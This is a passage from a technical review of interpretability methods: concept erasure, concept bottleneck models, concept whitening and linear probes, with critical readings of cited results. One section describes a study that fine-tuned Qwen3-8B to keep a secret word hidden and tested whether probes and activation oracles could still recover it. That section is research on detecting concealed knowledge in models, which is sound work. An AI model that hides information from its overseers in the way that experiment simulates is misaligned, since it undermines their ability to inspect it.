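Holstege and colleagues measured such damage in Llama language models. They gave the models sentence openings about people in various occupations and looked at how likely each model was to continue with "he" rather than "she". Some occupation words, such as "plumber", suggest a gender only by stereotype, while others, such as "waitress", state it. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, one extra point on a scale of male stereotypes multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.98, and one extra point on a scale of factual maleness multiplied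 them by 19.02. After LEACE had removed the stereotype from the last layer, the multiplier for stereotypes was 0.88, close to the 1 that would mean no effect. The multiplier for factual maleness had fallen to 7.68, so LEACE had removed more than the stereotype.

Their alternative removes the same direction but preserves the covariance between the activations and a second label, here the factual gender. It kept the factual figure at 13.43. In two Llama 2 models, though, that figure rose well above its original value, from 15.71 to 24.27 in one, so the method can exaggerate what it is meant to preserve. Its advantage also disappears if one trains a new linear classifier on the result without regularisation, since all projections that remove the same directions then lead to the same predictions, as Holstege and colleagues proved. The choice of projection still matters when studying an existing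 network, because its later layers stay frozen.

When a concept has little to do with the task, removing it can be harmless or even useful. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) used LEACE to erase a document's language from its activations and then searched for summaries of the same Swiss court case in another language. The search improved in every comparison except one, where it was already perfect.

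*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows the opposite case in 19,237 chest x-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat that condition. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

They proved that with such an association no linear method can do everything one would want. Suppose that a linear score for collapsed lungs gives away nothing about tubes beyond the diagnosis, so that among patients with the same diagnosis its average is the same with or without a tube. The average for all patients with tubes must then exceed the average for all those without by

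(0.88 − 0.11) × (average score with a collapsed lung − average score without one).

LEACE makes this difference zero. Since 0.77 isn't zero, the second factor must be zero, so the score can't help predict the diagnosis linearly. After LEACE, any score that does help must carry some information about tubes within at least one diagnosis.

Both kinds of damage occurred in the experiment. After LEACE, the AUROC of a linear classifier for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731. Some of this loss could be desirable, since the classifier may have been detecting the tube instead of the collapsed lung, but the AUROC also fell from 0.886 to 0.808 on images without tubes. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the strongest classifiers that He and colleagues tried could still detect the tube with an AUROC of 0.771, down from 0.870 before LEACE.

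He and colleagues then changed LEACE so that it equalises the averages within each diagnosis instead of overall. The linear classifier for collapsed lungs kept an AUROC of 0.865, and the tube was no easier to detect than after ordinary LEACE. Across 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities, the change helped mainly when the two attributes were strongly associated.

After ordinary LEACE, the AUROC of a nonlinear classifier for collapsed lungs fell only from 0.918 to 0.897, so most of the information the linear classifier had lost was still in the activations in another form. The erased concept can remain in the same way, and the later layers of a network may be able to use it because they are usually nonlinear. If a network still grades knees accurately after spurs are erased with LEACE, it may not rely on spurs, or it may still detect them in a way that no linear probe can.

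## Adding a concept layer to a network already trained

A hospital that already has an accurate network may be reluctant to train a bottleneck from scratch, since that takes concept labels for the whole training set. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) proposed keeping the trained network up to its last layer, fitting linear probes to the activations there, and training a new label predictor that receives only the probes' scores.

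### The post-hoc bottleneck

The method has three steps:

1. Fit a CAV **v**ⱼ for each concept on a list. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used 50 images with the concept and 50 without, which can come from a different collection than the task images. Together the CAVs form a concept bank.
2. For a new input with activations **a**, compute one score per concept, sⱼ = (**a** · **v**ⱼ) / ‖**v**ⱼ‖².
3. Train a label predictor g that gives each class a weighted sum of the scores, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to exactly zero. A person can then read the few that remain.

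In a model that classified skin lesions, the concepts with the largest weights for "malignant" were blue-whitish veils, atypical pigment networks and irregular streaks, which dermatologists also look for.

If the concept bank leaves out something the task needs, accuracy falls. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore offer an optional residual path, which makes the prediction

ŷ = g(**s**) + r(**a**),

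where r is a second linear predictor that receives all the activations. They train g first and freeze it, so that r learns only to make up for what g gets wrong. The table shows AUROC for the skin lesions and accuracy for the rest, all in percent. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Data | Concepts | Original model | Post-hoc bottleneck | With residual path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 170 | 88.8 | 77.7 | 87.1 |
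| CIFAR-100 | 170 | 70.1 | 52.0 | 68.0 |
| CUB birds | 112 | 61.2 | 58.8 | 61.0 |
| Skin lesions | 8 | 96.3 | 94.7 | 96.2 |
| Skin lesions, second collection | 8 | 82.1 | 73.6 | 80.1 |

The bottleneck lost 11 points on CIFAR-10 and more than 8 on the second skin collection, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues are generous in calling it comparable to the original everywhere except CIFAR-100. On the bird images, a jointly trained concept layer on the same frozen features reached 62.9%, but it needed about 20 times as many concept annotations to match the post-hoc version.

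The residual path restores most of the accuracy by bypassing the concepts. On the two CIFAR datasets, it mostly changed predictions the bottleneck was unsure about, and the changes corrected mistakes. But the concept weights alone no longer determine the answer, and the method doesn't limit how much r contributes.

A post-hoc bottleneck also lets people correct the label predictor itself, instead of one prediction at a time. Yuksekgonul and colleagues set up ten tests in which a class appeared with a misleading concept during training. In one, every training photograph of a table also showed a dog, and the test photographs did not. For each test, they set the misleading concept's weight to zero for that class and scaled up the other weights to compensate. Average accuracy rose from 65.6% to 75.0%, nearly half the gain from retraining on images like the test images. With the residual path,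 it rose only from 65.7% to 71.3%, probably because r could still detect the misleading concept.

In a related study, 30 volunteers chose which concepts to remove without knowing what was misleading. They took 34 seconds per model on average, and accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%. Removing the same number of concepts at random slightly lowered that accuracy.

### Concept labels from other models

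Even 50 images per concept can be hard to find. CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, can supply concept vectors without them because its training places images near their captions in a shared space. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used CLIP's vector for the word "stripes" as the CAV for stripes. With 527 such concepts instead of 170 from labelled images, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 52% to 60%. The method works only if the network is CLIP's own image encoder, and they warn that CLIP is less reliable for specialised concepts such as blue-whitish veils.

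In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to any network. They asked GPT-3 which features matter for recognising each class and discarded suggestions that were too long, too close to a class name, near-duplicates or absent from the training images. They used CLIP to score every training image for each remaining concept. They then trained a linear layer on the frozen network to reproduce the pattern of these scores, with extra emphasis on the highest-scoring images. Finally, they dropped any concept that the layer reproduced poorly and fitted a sparse label predictor with 25 to 35 weights per class.

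The result was the first concept bottleneck for ImageNet. It had 4,505 concepts and was 72.0% accurate, compared with 76.1% for the original network. On the birds, Oikarinen and colleagues report 74.3% accuracy and quote 59.6% for the post-hoc bottleneck, but most of this difference comes from the baselines. Although both groups started from the same public bird network, Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured its accuracy as 61.2% and Oikarinen and colleagues as 76.7%. Each bottleneck lost 2.4 points against the baseline its own group measured.

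*VLG-CBM* (2024) replaces CLIP's scores with yes-or-no labels from an object detector, which has to find the concept in the image. This should help with suggested concepts that an image can't show, such as "spicy" or "loud". However, *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) reports that information about the class still leaks into the labels, because the annotation depends on the image's class.

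Machine labels can also be wrong. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, tested three methods of this kind on three datasets and gave each the concept list that human annotators had used. The machine labels sometimes differed considerably from the human ones, even with a good list. Models often predicted the right class from poor concepts, so task accuracy was a poor measure of concept quality.

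### Concept whitening

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, had earlier proposed changing the network itself. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which shift and rescale each feature to mean 0 and variance 1. Chen and colleagues replace one of these with a layer that computes

**z** = **Q**ᵀ**W**(**a** − **μ**).

Subtracting the mean **μ** and multiplying by **W** whitens the activations, which makes the features uncorrelated. Whitened data stays white under any rotation, so the rotation **Q** can be chosen freely. Training adjusts **Q** so that images of the first concept have high values on the first axis, images of the second concept have high values on the second axis, and so on. The concept images can come from a separate collection from the task images. Most training steps use task images and leave **Q** fixed, and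 after every 20 batches, training adjusts **Q** using the concept images.

One pass through the data was enough to add the concept layer to a trained network. On Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, adding the layer changed the accuracy of four networks by at most 0.6 points. The average cosine similarity between images of different concepts fell from about 0.74 to 0.05. The layer's axes also generally ranked concept images better than CAVs fitted to the original network did.

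Uncorrelated axes are a poor fit for correlated concepts. Suppose bone spurs and joint space narrowing have a correlation of 0.8. If two uncorrelated axes match their concepts equally well, each can have a correlation of at most (√1.8 + √0.2) / 2 ≈ 0.89 with its own concept, however well the network detects both. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem, using airplanes and sky as an example, and suggest giving related concepts a shared group of axes.

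Concept whitening also isn't a bottleneck. Chen and colleagues aligned three to seven axes at a time, and the later layers still received the unaligned axes. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compare this to their residual path.

The methods differ in what they need and in how much of the original network they keep:

| Method | Concept information needed | What stays unchanged | What the label predictor receives |
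|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc bottleneck | Some labelled images per concept, or CLIP's text vectors | Everything before the last layer | Concept scores |
| Post-hoc bottleneck with residual path | The same | Everything before the last layer | Concept scores and all activations |
| Label-free bottleneck | Concept names and a vision-language model | Everything before the last layer | Concept scores |
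| Concept whitening | Labelled images per concept | The design, apart from one layer; the weights change | Features computed from all axes, named or not |

### Random directions in place of concepts

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested whether high task accuracy is evidence of good concepts. They filled the concept bank with random directions, froze it and trained only the label predictor. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose with the number of directions and approached that of a classifier without a concept layer. Bottlenecks with named concepts from labelled images or vision-language models did only marginally better than bottlenecks with the same number of random directions. The results were similar on CIFAR-10, the bird dataset and a set of artificial images.

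Random scores work because the label predictor can use them to reconstruct the activations. In a layer with two units, for example, two arbitrary directions might give the scores

s₁ = a₁ + 2a₂ and s₂ = 3a₁ − a₂.

Neither score means anything, but together they determine both units:

a₁ = (s₁ + 2s₂) / 7 and a₂ = (3s₁ − s₂) / 7.

Any weighted sum of the units, including the one the original last layer computed for each class, is therefore also a weighted sum of the scores.

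A layer may have thousands of units, but its activations usually vary in far fewer dimensions. If they lie in a flat subspace with m dimensions, m random scores are almost certainly enough to reconstruct them exactly. If they lie on a curved surface with m dimensions, the number of random scores needed to preserve its shape grows in proportion to m but only logarithmically with the number of units. The label predictor may then have to be nonlinear to use the scores fully. Schmalwasser and colleagues also trained a linear decoder to recover the activations from the random scores, and its error fell steadily as they added directions.

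Named concepts, like random directions, allow this reconstruction if there are enough of them and their directions are independent. The ImageNet model of Oikarinen and colleagues had 4,505 concepts on top of 2,048 features, so its concept layer may have discarded almost no information. *VLG-CBM* recommends comparing models at a fixed, small number of contributing concepts, such as five per prediction. This is a sensible control because little can be reconstructed from five scores.

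### Concepts learned from the wrong images

To measure the concepts directly, Schmalwasser and colleagues used artificial images of coloured, textured shapes, of the kind Nicolson and colleagues had designed. The task was to classify pictures of a single object into 36 classes, such as "red striped square". They trained concept probes on different sets of images and compared two label predictors for each. One learned from the concept scores in the usual way, and the other applied the correct rule, which maps red, striped and square to "red striped square".

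| Source of the concept images or labels | Concept accuracy on its own data (%) | Concept accuracy on task images (%) | Learned label predictor (%) | Correct rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task images | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Images with several objects, all showing the concept | 100 | 70 | 100 | 99 |
| Images with several objects, at least one showing the concept | 82 | 89 | 100 | 85 |
| Visually different images | 98 | 77 | 100 | 21 |
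| Task images, 25% of true labels flipped at random | 75 | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| Task images labelled by CLIP | 79 | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| Task images labelled by DINOv3 | 85 | 58 | 100 | 78 |
| Task images labelled by Grounding DINO | 74 | 85 | 100 | 4 |

The fourth row is the most worrying for ordinary use, since researchers often take concept images from a general collection. The probes were 98% accurate on the images they came from but 77% accurate on the task images. Even 77% may be little better than always answering "absent". If the 36 classes cover every combination of shape, colour and texture, there are at least ten concepts and each image shows three, so "absent" is right at least 70% of the time. The learned label predictor still classified every image correctly, presumably by using whatever information about the activations the scores contained. The correct rule was right only 21% of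 the time because it works only if each score measures the concept it is named after.

Concept accuracy can also understate how good the probes are. In the second row it was only 70%, but the correct rule worked almost perfectly. The probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the true ones, so the problem was probably the thresholds. A rule that compares scores with each other can still work when a threshold is misplaced.

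#### A bound on the damage

Schmalwasser and colleagues explain the failure with a result from domain adaptation theory. A probe's error on the task images is at most the sum of four terms: its error on the concept images, half the distance between the two sets of activations, an allowance for limited data, and the lowest combined error any single probe could have on both sets. They assume the last term is negligible, meaning that one probe could recognise the concept in both sets even though it looks different in each.

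The distance has a technical definition, but a simple experiment can estimate it. The researcher trains a classifier to tell from the activations whether an image belongs to the concept set or the task set. If its error rate is ε, the estimated distance is

2(1 − 2ε).

A classifier that can only guess has ε = 0.5, and the distance is 0. If it is wrong 10% of the time, the distance is 1.6, and half of that, 0.8, already allows the probe to be wrong on 80% of the task images. The bound is therefore a weak guarantee, but it can help a researcher choose between concept sets. Across pairs of the artificial image sets, the correlation between the estimated distance and the actual change in the probes' error was more than 0.9. It was above 0.85 for the birds and a general concept collection called Broden, although two collections provide few pairs to compare. The check's great advantage is that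 it needs no concept labels for the task images.

### Mistakes that follow a pattern

Labelling the task images themselves avoids the shift between image sets, but it requires a source of labels. The last four rows of the table show that the number of wrong labels isn't the main factor in probe accuracy. The probes were still 98% accurate with a quarter of the labels flipped at random, but only 56% accurate with labels from CLIP.

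The reason lies in how a probe learns. For logistic regression, an image with activations **a**, predicted probability p and label t contributes (p − t)**a** to the gradient of the loss. Training on machine labels t̃ stops when the average of (p − t̃)**a** is zero. At that point, the gradient for the true labels is

average of (t̃ − t)**a**.

If this is also zero, the probe is as good as one trained on the true labels. It is zero if the machine labels are right, or if their errors average out to zero and are uncorrelated with every unit's activation. If the labeling model marks a boat in every image that contains water, its errors are correlated with the units that respond to water, and the probe learns to label water as a boat.

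Schmalwasser and colleagues found almost no correlation between random flips and the activations, but significant correlations for all three labelling models. Random flips don't strictly satisfy the condition either, since a flip can only add a concept that is absent or remove one that is present. But flipping a quarter of the labels turns a probability p into 0.25 + 0.5p, which moves it towards 0.5 without crossing it. The boundary at 0.5 therefore doesn't move, which probably explains why the noise did so little harm.

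They also propose using the average correlation to rank labelling models, but their results don't support this. Grounding DINO, the object detector, had the lowest correlation (0.142), followed by CLIP (0.152) and DINOv3 (0.155). But the correct rule was right 4% of the time with Grounding DINO's labels, 54% with CLIP's and 78% with DINOv3's, so ranking the models by lowest correlation would put them in exactly the wrong order. Grounding DINO had mostly failed to detect the concepts at all. It learned from natural photographs, so plain shapes on a white background were an unfair test. Still, errors on 50 of the bird attributes also correlated significantly with the activations for all three models, so the problem isn't limited to artificial images.

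### Two linear layers in a row

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, traced a similar failure to the design of these models. In most post-hoc bottlenecks, one linear layer turns the activations into concept scores and another turns the scores into class scores. If the matrices of weights are **W**_c and **W**_f, the whole computation is

**W**_f(**W**_c**a**) = (**W**_f**W**_c)**a** = **Wa**,

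which is a class probe. If the concept directions cover all the dimensions in which the activations vary, **W**_f can be chosen to produce any class probe at all, and the concepts place no restriction on the model. On a version of ImageNet with 100 classes, Tapli and colleagues reached more than 85% accuracy with random strings of letters as concepts, and again with terms from Roman law.

Such a model can still be meaningful despite the algebra. A class probe that happens to be a sum of accurate detectors for red and striped still usefully describes what the model computes, and a short concept list does restrict which class probes are possible. Koh and colleagues' bird bottleneck models also had two linear layers in a row, but the features below those layers had also learned from the concept labels.

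Tapli and colleagues' repair is to compute the concept scores with a small network of two layers, which sets negative values to zero in between. The two stages then no longer reduce to one matrix. With random strings as concepts, accuracy fell by about 25 points. To recover some of the accuracy lost to the bottleneck, they also train the label predictor to imitate the outputs of a class probe on the same features:

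| Data | Without imitation (%) | With imitation (%) | Class probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 82.27 | 85.47 | 91.30 |
| Places365 | 33.64 | 35.44 | 47.33 |

The repair makes accuracy depend only partly on the concepts. With meaningless strings, accuracy falls 25 points, from 85% to about 60%, but guessing would be right only 1% of the time. Tapli and colleagues say that the new models still need checking for leakage.

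They also suggest testing a concept list before training anything. A vision-language model scores each image for every concept, and the entropy of the 100 highest scores measures how evenly they are spread. A perfectly even spread would give ln 100 ≈ 4.61, while a relevant list should produce a few high scores and so lower entropy. For ImageNet, the entropy was 3.66 for relevant concepts and 4.50 for Roman law. For the birds, it was 4.31 for the human attributes and 4.49 for Roman law, so the test separates good lists from bad ones less clearly on specialised data.

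### Explaining the original network or replacing it

These methods mostly replace the original network. Concept whitening changes its weights, and a post-hoc bottleneck discards its last layer and learns a new one from the task labels. The new layer need not make the same mistakes as the old one. On CIFAR-10, where the accuracies were 88.8% and 77.7%, the two models disagreed on at least 11% of the images. Even equally accurate models can disagree, because they can misclassify different images.

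If the original network's last layer is linear, one can describe that network by splitting its existing weights instead of training new ones. One part is what the CAVs account for, and the other is a remainder. For example, if the class score is 3a₁ + a₂ and the CAV for stripes is (1, 0), the score is three times the stripes score plus a remainder, a₂, that the concept doesn't account for. Interpretable basis decomposition, an older method, works this way. Oikarinen and colleagues note that it preserves accuracy but leaves some features uninterpretable. The remainder is useful to someone who wants to understand the original network, because its size shows how much the concepts fail to explain.

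In *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) try to find concepts that capture enough of each image vector that the rest can be discarded. They extract candidate concepts from CLIP's image encoder, have a language model name them, and select the ones whose text vectors best reconstruct the image vectors. They then represent each image as a weighted sum of a few concept vectors and give the label predictor only that sum. Average accuracy over 11 datasets was 86.97%, compared with 87.38% for a class probe on the full image vectors.

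This keeps much more of what the encoder represents than a fixed list of concepts would. But random directions succeeded through the same reconstruction, so the small loss of accuracy is no evidence that the concept names are right. The model also still uses a new label predictor, so a radiologist who used it to find out why her original network gave a knee grade 3 would first have to check that the new model gives the same grade.

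## Probes and built-in concepts in large pretrained models

The standard models in the 2020 comparison each had a narrow task, either grading a knee or naming a bird. A network that only has to produce a grade can discard whatever the grade doesn't require. Large language models learn to predict missing or upcoming words in text on almost every subject, and nearly any concept that people write about helps with some of these predictions. For example, if a review is hostile so far, its next sentence will probably be hostile too. We should therefore expect such a model to retain far more concepts than a knee grader does, though perhaps not in a form that a linear probe can detect.

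### Which activations to probe

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a separate vector for every token. A text of 20 tokens has 20 vectors per layer, but a linear probe takes one vector as input. Researchers usually use the last token's vector or the average of all the vectors. In most language models, a token's vector can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole text.

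Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, compared the two choices for the concepts of ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They had GPT-4o rewrite each of a set of passages from old books in two versions, one with the concept and one without, keeping the sentence structure. GPT-4o then labelled every example again, and they kept only the pairs whose two labels differed, which left 11,854 examples for ambition. They fitted linear probes to every layer of seven language models and gave the fullest results for Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers with 4,096 units each.

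The ambition probe on the last token was 81% accurate at the first layer, 91% at layer 15 and 92% at the last layer. Averaging over the tokens was more accurate in most layers, though the difference shrank with depth. Even a probe on the average of the word vectors that enter the first layer was 87% accurate. These vectors don't depend on context, so that probe can only use which words occur. Because its accuracy is only five points below the last layer's 92%, the 92% is weaker evidence than it seems that Llama computes something like ambition.

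Averaging did better on short examples, but the last-token probe tracked changes better in longer texts. Abdelwahab and colleagues generated 50 stories of 32 sentences each, in which ambition appeared only in the two sentences joining the paragraphs. The last-token probe's average output across the stories rose above 0.5 in those sentences and fell again afterwards. A running average over all the tokens so far didn't follow the changes, because one ambitious sentence has little effect on the average of a long text. The last token is therefore the better choice for monitoring a conversation.

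When they shuffled the training labels, accuracy on new sentences fell to about 50%, as it would for any probe. Their other control is more convincing because it used a probe too small to learn much of the task itself. They compressed the activations before fitting the probe, and at the last layer it was still 84% accurate with 40 dimensions and 88% with 80.

Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the labels, because GPT-4o's labelling only had to agree with people 90% of the time. But one language model wrote all the examples, so the probes could be less accurate on ordinary text.

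### Concepts that are missing and answers that are wrong

*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* examines six models with fewer than 4 billion weights. Each has a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. The encoder computes a vector for every patch of an image, and the projector converts these vectors into a form the language model can take as input. The images came from a driving simulator, in sets that were identical except for one concept, such as whether a pedestrian was present or which of a truck's blinkers was on. For most concepts, the researchers trained the probes on images from several simulated towns and tested them on images from another.

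Storing the vectors of all the patches would have taken too much space, so the researchers averaged them, which loses the positions of things. For concepts that involve left and right, they also averaged the left and right parts of the image separately and joined the two results. They report accuracy on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

(accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy).

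Probes detected pedestrians almost perfectly from the middle layers of the vision encoder onwards at distances up to 20 metres, and less well at 30 to 50 metres. For truck blinkers, probes on the encoder's averaged activations scored close to zero, but for nearby trucks the score jumped from roughly 10% to 90% within one or two middle layers of the language model. Averaging the left and right activations separately already gave scores at 5 metres of about 85% in one model's encoder and 73% in another's. The encoder therefore already held the information, spread across positions, and the language model converted it into a single direction. Probing only the averaged encoder activations would have wrongly suggested that the models did not represent the blinker.

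This conversion did not happen for the direction in which a pedestrian was walking, so broad training does not make every useful concept readable. At 5 metres, probes could partly read the direction from the encoder when left and right were separate, but never satisfactorily from the language model's layers. Two models with extra training on spatial reasoning, and one with extra training on driving, showed broadly the same pattern.

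#### Readable, but the answer is still wrong

The researchers also asked each model about the concept and compared its answers with a probe on the last token of the final layer. Only one linear step separates this layer from the scores for the possible answers, so any information a linear probe finds there is in a form the output step could use. The researchers call it a perceptual failure when both the probe and the answers are poor, and a cognitive failure when the probe is accurate but the answers are wrong. In InternVL3.5, the probe identified the active blinker almost perfectly at 5 metres, while the model's own answers were close to chance.

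This is good evidence that a wrong answer doesn't imply a missing concept, but the comparison favours the probe. The probe was trained on 400 images per class to make exactly this choice, while the model had no such training. Because the images differed only in the blinker, the probe could succeed by detecting a bright spot on one side, even if nothing in the model connected that spot to the words "left blinker".

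Two checks reduce this worry for some concepts. Adding a probe's direction to the activations could change a model's description of the scene in the intended way, for example by removing a pedestrian from it, although this didn't work for orientation. Probes trained on simulator images also worked on real photographs. Depending on the model, their accuracy was 82–98% on 168 photographs for the presence of a pedestrian, and 62–90% on 52 photographs for the number of pedestrians. However, blinkers, which had produced one of the largest gaps between probe and answer, weren't tested on photographs.

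### What drives a probe's score

An accurate probe may be responding to something simpler than the concept. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* traces which features inside a language model raise a probe's score on a particular prompt and, separately, which raise the score of the model's next token. It finds these features by approximating part of each layer with a transcoder, a network that reproduces that part's output as a sum of a few features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. Despite its title, the paper doesn't follow how the probe's direction forms during training.

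In Gemma-2-2B, two features from the first layer provided most of the signal for toxicity. One responded to insults about people's mental capacity and the other to expletives and slurs, so the toxicity probe also relied heavily on vocabulary. The most informative feature for sentiment appeared in 87 of 100 prompts and responded almost equally to positive and negative ones. It seems to detect that a text is a film review more than whether the reviewer liked the film.

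Removing the features that appeared only in the toxicity trace lowered the average probe score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the next token for any prompt. Removing the features that appeared only in the next-token trace changed the next token for every prompt and left the probe score at 101.8. The paper concludes that the mechanisms that represent a concept are separate from those that produce the output.

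That conclusion is too strong. The method selects features that matter for one result but not the other, so some separation is expected. Removing the features that the two traces shared lowered the toxicity score by 66 and changed the token in 38% of prompts, which suggests substantial overlap. The test also covers only a single token, and toxicity could affect the rest of a reply. For truthfulness in Llama-3.2-1B, removing the probe-only features left the probe's score essentially unchanged, so the separation did not appear in one direction.

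#### Recognising the checkpoint

Probes can also detect which copy of a model produced the activations. This becomes a problem when researchers create examples of a concept by fine-tuning a model (training it further). *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game about a secret word without saying it. This produced 20 checkpoints, or saved sets of weights, four for each of five words, including "leaf" and "moon".

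Linear probes identified the secret word with nearly perfect accuracy, even when the prompt had nothing to do with the game. But the training and test data included examples from the same checkpoints, and each checkpoint had only one word. A probe could therefore predict the word by identifying the checkpoint, much as one can look up a bird's attributes from its species.

Suppose fine-tuning shifts each checkpoint's activations by a different random vector. With only 20 checkpoints and thousands of dimensions, linear probes can almost certainly separate any division of the shifts into five groups. If the shifts are large compared with the variation within a checkpoint, the probes will be nearly perfect even if no checkpoint represents its word.

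Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge this limitation. They treat the high accuracy on unrelated prompts as evidence of a persistent trace of the checkpoint, not as proof that the model was using the word. A better test would hold out entire checkpoints. Each word has four, so a probe could be trained on three and tested on identifying the word in the fourth.

They also used a method that needs no trained probe. They subtracted the original model's average activations from the fine-tuned model's, passed the difference through the model's output layer and checked how highly the secret word ranked. It ranked highly when cooperative models were giving hints about the word. This independent evidence was weakest for refusals and unrelated prompts, where the probe's success was most surprising. Some results for those prompts were close to those for shuffled labels.

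The probes were a preliminary check in a study of activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. For models that were trained only on the game and that would give hints, an oracle trained on the original Qwen model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 35% for an oracle trained on a model with the same secret word. Training an oracle, which is more flexible than a linear probe, on activations that contain a concept can therefore make it worse at reporting that concept.

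### Language models with a concept layer

The alternative is to build the concepts into the language model. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) did this for text classification and generation in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*. Their classifier resembles the label-free bottlenecks for images. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews, and a smaller model that turns sentences into vectors scores the training texts in place of CLIP. Each of the four datasets had between 208 and 476 concepts. A correction sets a score to zero if it is negative or if ChatGPT listed the concept for a class other than the text's own. The language model and the new concept layer then learn together to reproduce the corrected scores, whereas the image networks stay frozen.

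With the correction, the models were about as accurate as ordinary fine-tuned ones. On Yelp reviews, for instance, accuracy was 98.1% with the correction, 93.1% without it, and 97.8% for the ordinary model. But the correction adds information about the class to the concept labels. If a positive review complains about the price, its label for "overpriced" becomes zero because the review is positive. Training on these labels encourages the concept units to encode the class, so the extra accuracy is little evidence of how well they detect their concepts.

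Sun and colleagues had no independent labels to measure concept accuracy here. Instead, they asked online workers whether the texts that most activated a unit matched its concept, and the average rating was 4.12 out of 5. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often a unit misses the concept in other texts.

#### Generating text

For generation, they added a concept layer to Llama-3-8B, with one unit for each class in a dataset, such as sports news or business news. A few topics aren't enough to determine the next word, so the output layer also receives input from a second layer without concept labels. To keep concept information out of the second layer, they used adversarial training to make the concepts hard for a linear classifier to detect there.

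They compared concept accuracy with that of a Llama-3-8B fine-tuned to classify the same concepts directly. They also tested steering by setting one concept unit to a high value and the others to zero, then using a separate classifier to check whether the generated text matched that concept.

| Data | Accuracy, concept layer (%) | Accuracy, fine-tuned classifier (%) | Steering success (%) | Steering success without adversarial training (%) |
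|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 96.4 | 96.9 | 82 | 57 |
| Yelp reviews | 98.6 | 98.5 | 95 | 69 |
| News topics | 94.4 | 94.9 | 85 | 52 |
| Encyclopedia topics | 99.2 | 99.2 | 76 | 21 |

The concept layer was nearly as accurate as the classifier. That classifier adapted all its features to the concepts, so the comparison doesn't show how well a linear probe would predict the concepts from the original Llama's features.

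The last two columns are more informative. Adversarial training changed concept accuracy by less than half a point on every dataset, but it raised steering success on the encyclopedia topics from 21% to 76%. Without it, the model detected the topics about as well but mostly used the other layer to write its text. So even a model with built-in concepts can have high concept accuracy while its output hardly depends on the concept units.

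The loss in fluency is less clear. Sun and colleagues measured fluency with perplexity, which is high when another language model assigns the generated text a low probability. On Yelp reviews, perplexity was 13.0 for the concept model and 6.6 for the ordinary one, but on the encyclopedia topics it was 37.6 and 41.5. They consider the two models similar because broken text can score around 500, but the doubling on Yelp reviews still seems worrying.

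### Concepts from the start of training

*Concept Layers* (2025) criticises the models of Sun and colleagues for getting their concepts from an outside language model and for being specific to one task. Guide Labs, which develops interpretable models, has removed the restriction to one task with Steerling-8B, a general language model with 8 billion weights. It generates text by filling in masked tokens, several at a time.

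Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes a concept module between the main network and the output layer. It splits the vector **h** for each token into three parts,

**h** = **k** + **u** + **ε**,

where **k** is a weighted sum of vectors for named concepts, **u** is a weighted sum of vectors for concepts that the model found without labels, and **ε** is whatever remains. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* puts the numbers at about 33,000 named and 100,000 discovered concepts. Since the output layer is linear, the score of each possible token is the sum of one contribution from each concept and one from the remainder.

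The sum is exact for any concepts, even meaningless ones, because the remainder **ε** is defined as **h** minus the other two parts. The concepts' names come from the labels used in training, and the model's reliance on the concepts depends on training that often drops the remainder and penalises its use. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* reports that the concept module supplies over 84% of the contribution to token scores, and that removing the remainder has little effect on several benchmarks. That figure includes the discovered concepts, which had no human-readable labels during training, so the share from named concepts must be lower.

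#### Where the labels came from

The training set was too large to label by hand for 33,000 concepts, so Guide Labs had a language model assign short tags to 44 million passages. Guide Labs then grouped the tags into clusters, discarded incoherent clusters and merged near-duplicates. A smaller network learned to assign the resulting concepts and labelled 1.5 trillion tokens of text. The labels apply to whole passages, typically of about 150 tokens for web pages, so Steerling has to learn where in a passage each concept occurs.

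A language model rated the smaller network's labels on new passages as less relevant than the concepts derived directly from the tags, with averages of 2.94 and 3.50 on a scale from 1 to 5. People also rated how well the names of 34 concepts fitted the words most associated with them. The automatic names averaged 3.98, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. The human ratings are a good check on the names, but they don't test whether the labels are right for individual passages.

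#### Detection and cost

Steerling detected named concepts in held-out text with an AUC of 96.2%, presumably the same measure as AUROC. Detection at this level is still imprecise for rare concepts. If a concept occurs in one passage in a thousand, about 38 of the 999 passages without it will, on average, score higher than the one with it. If the held-out labels came from the same labelling network, the score also counts agreement with that network's mistakes as correct.

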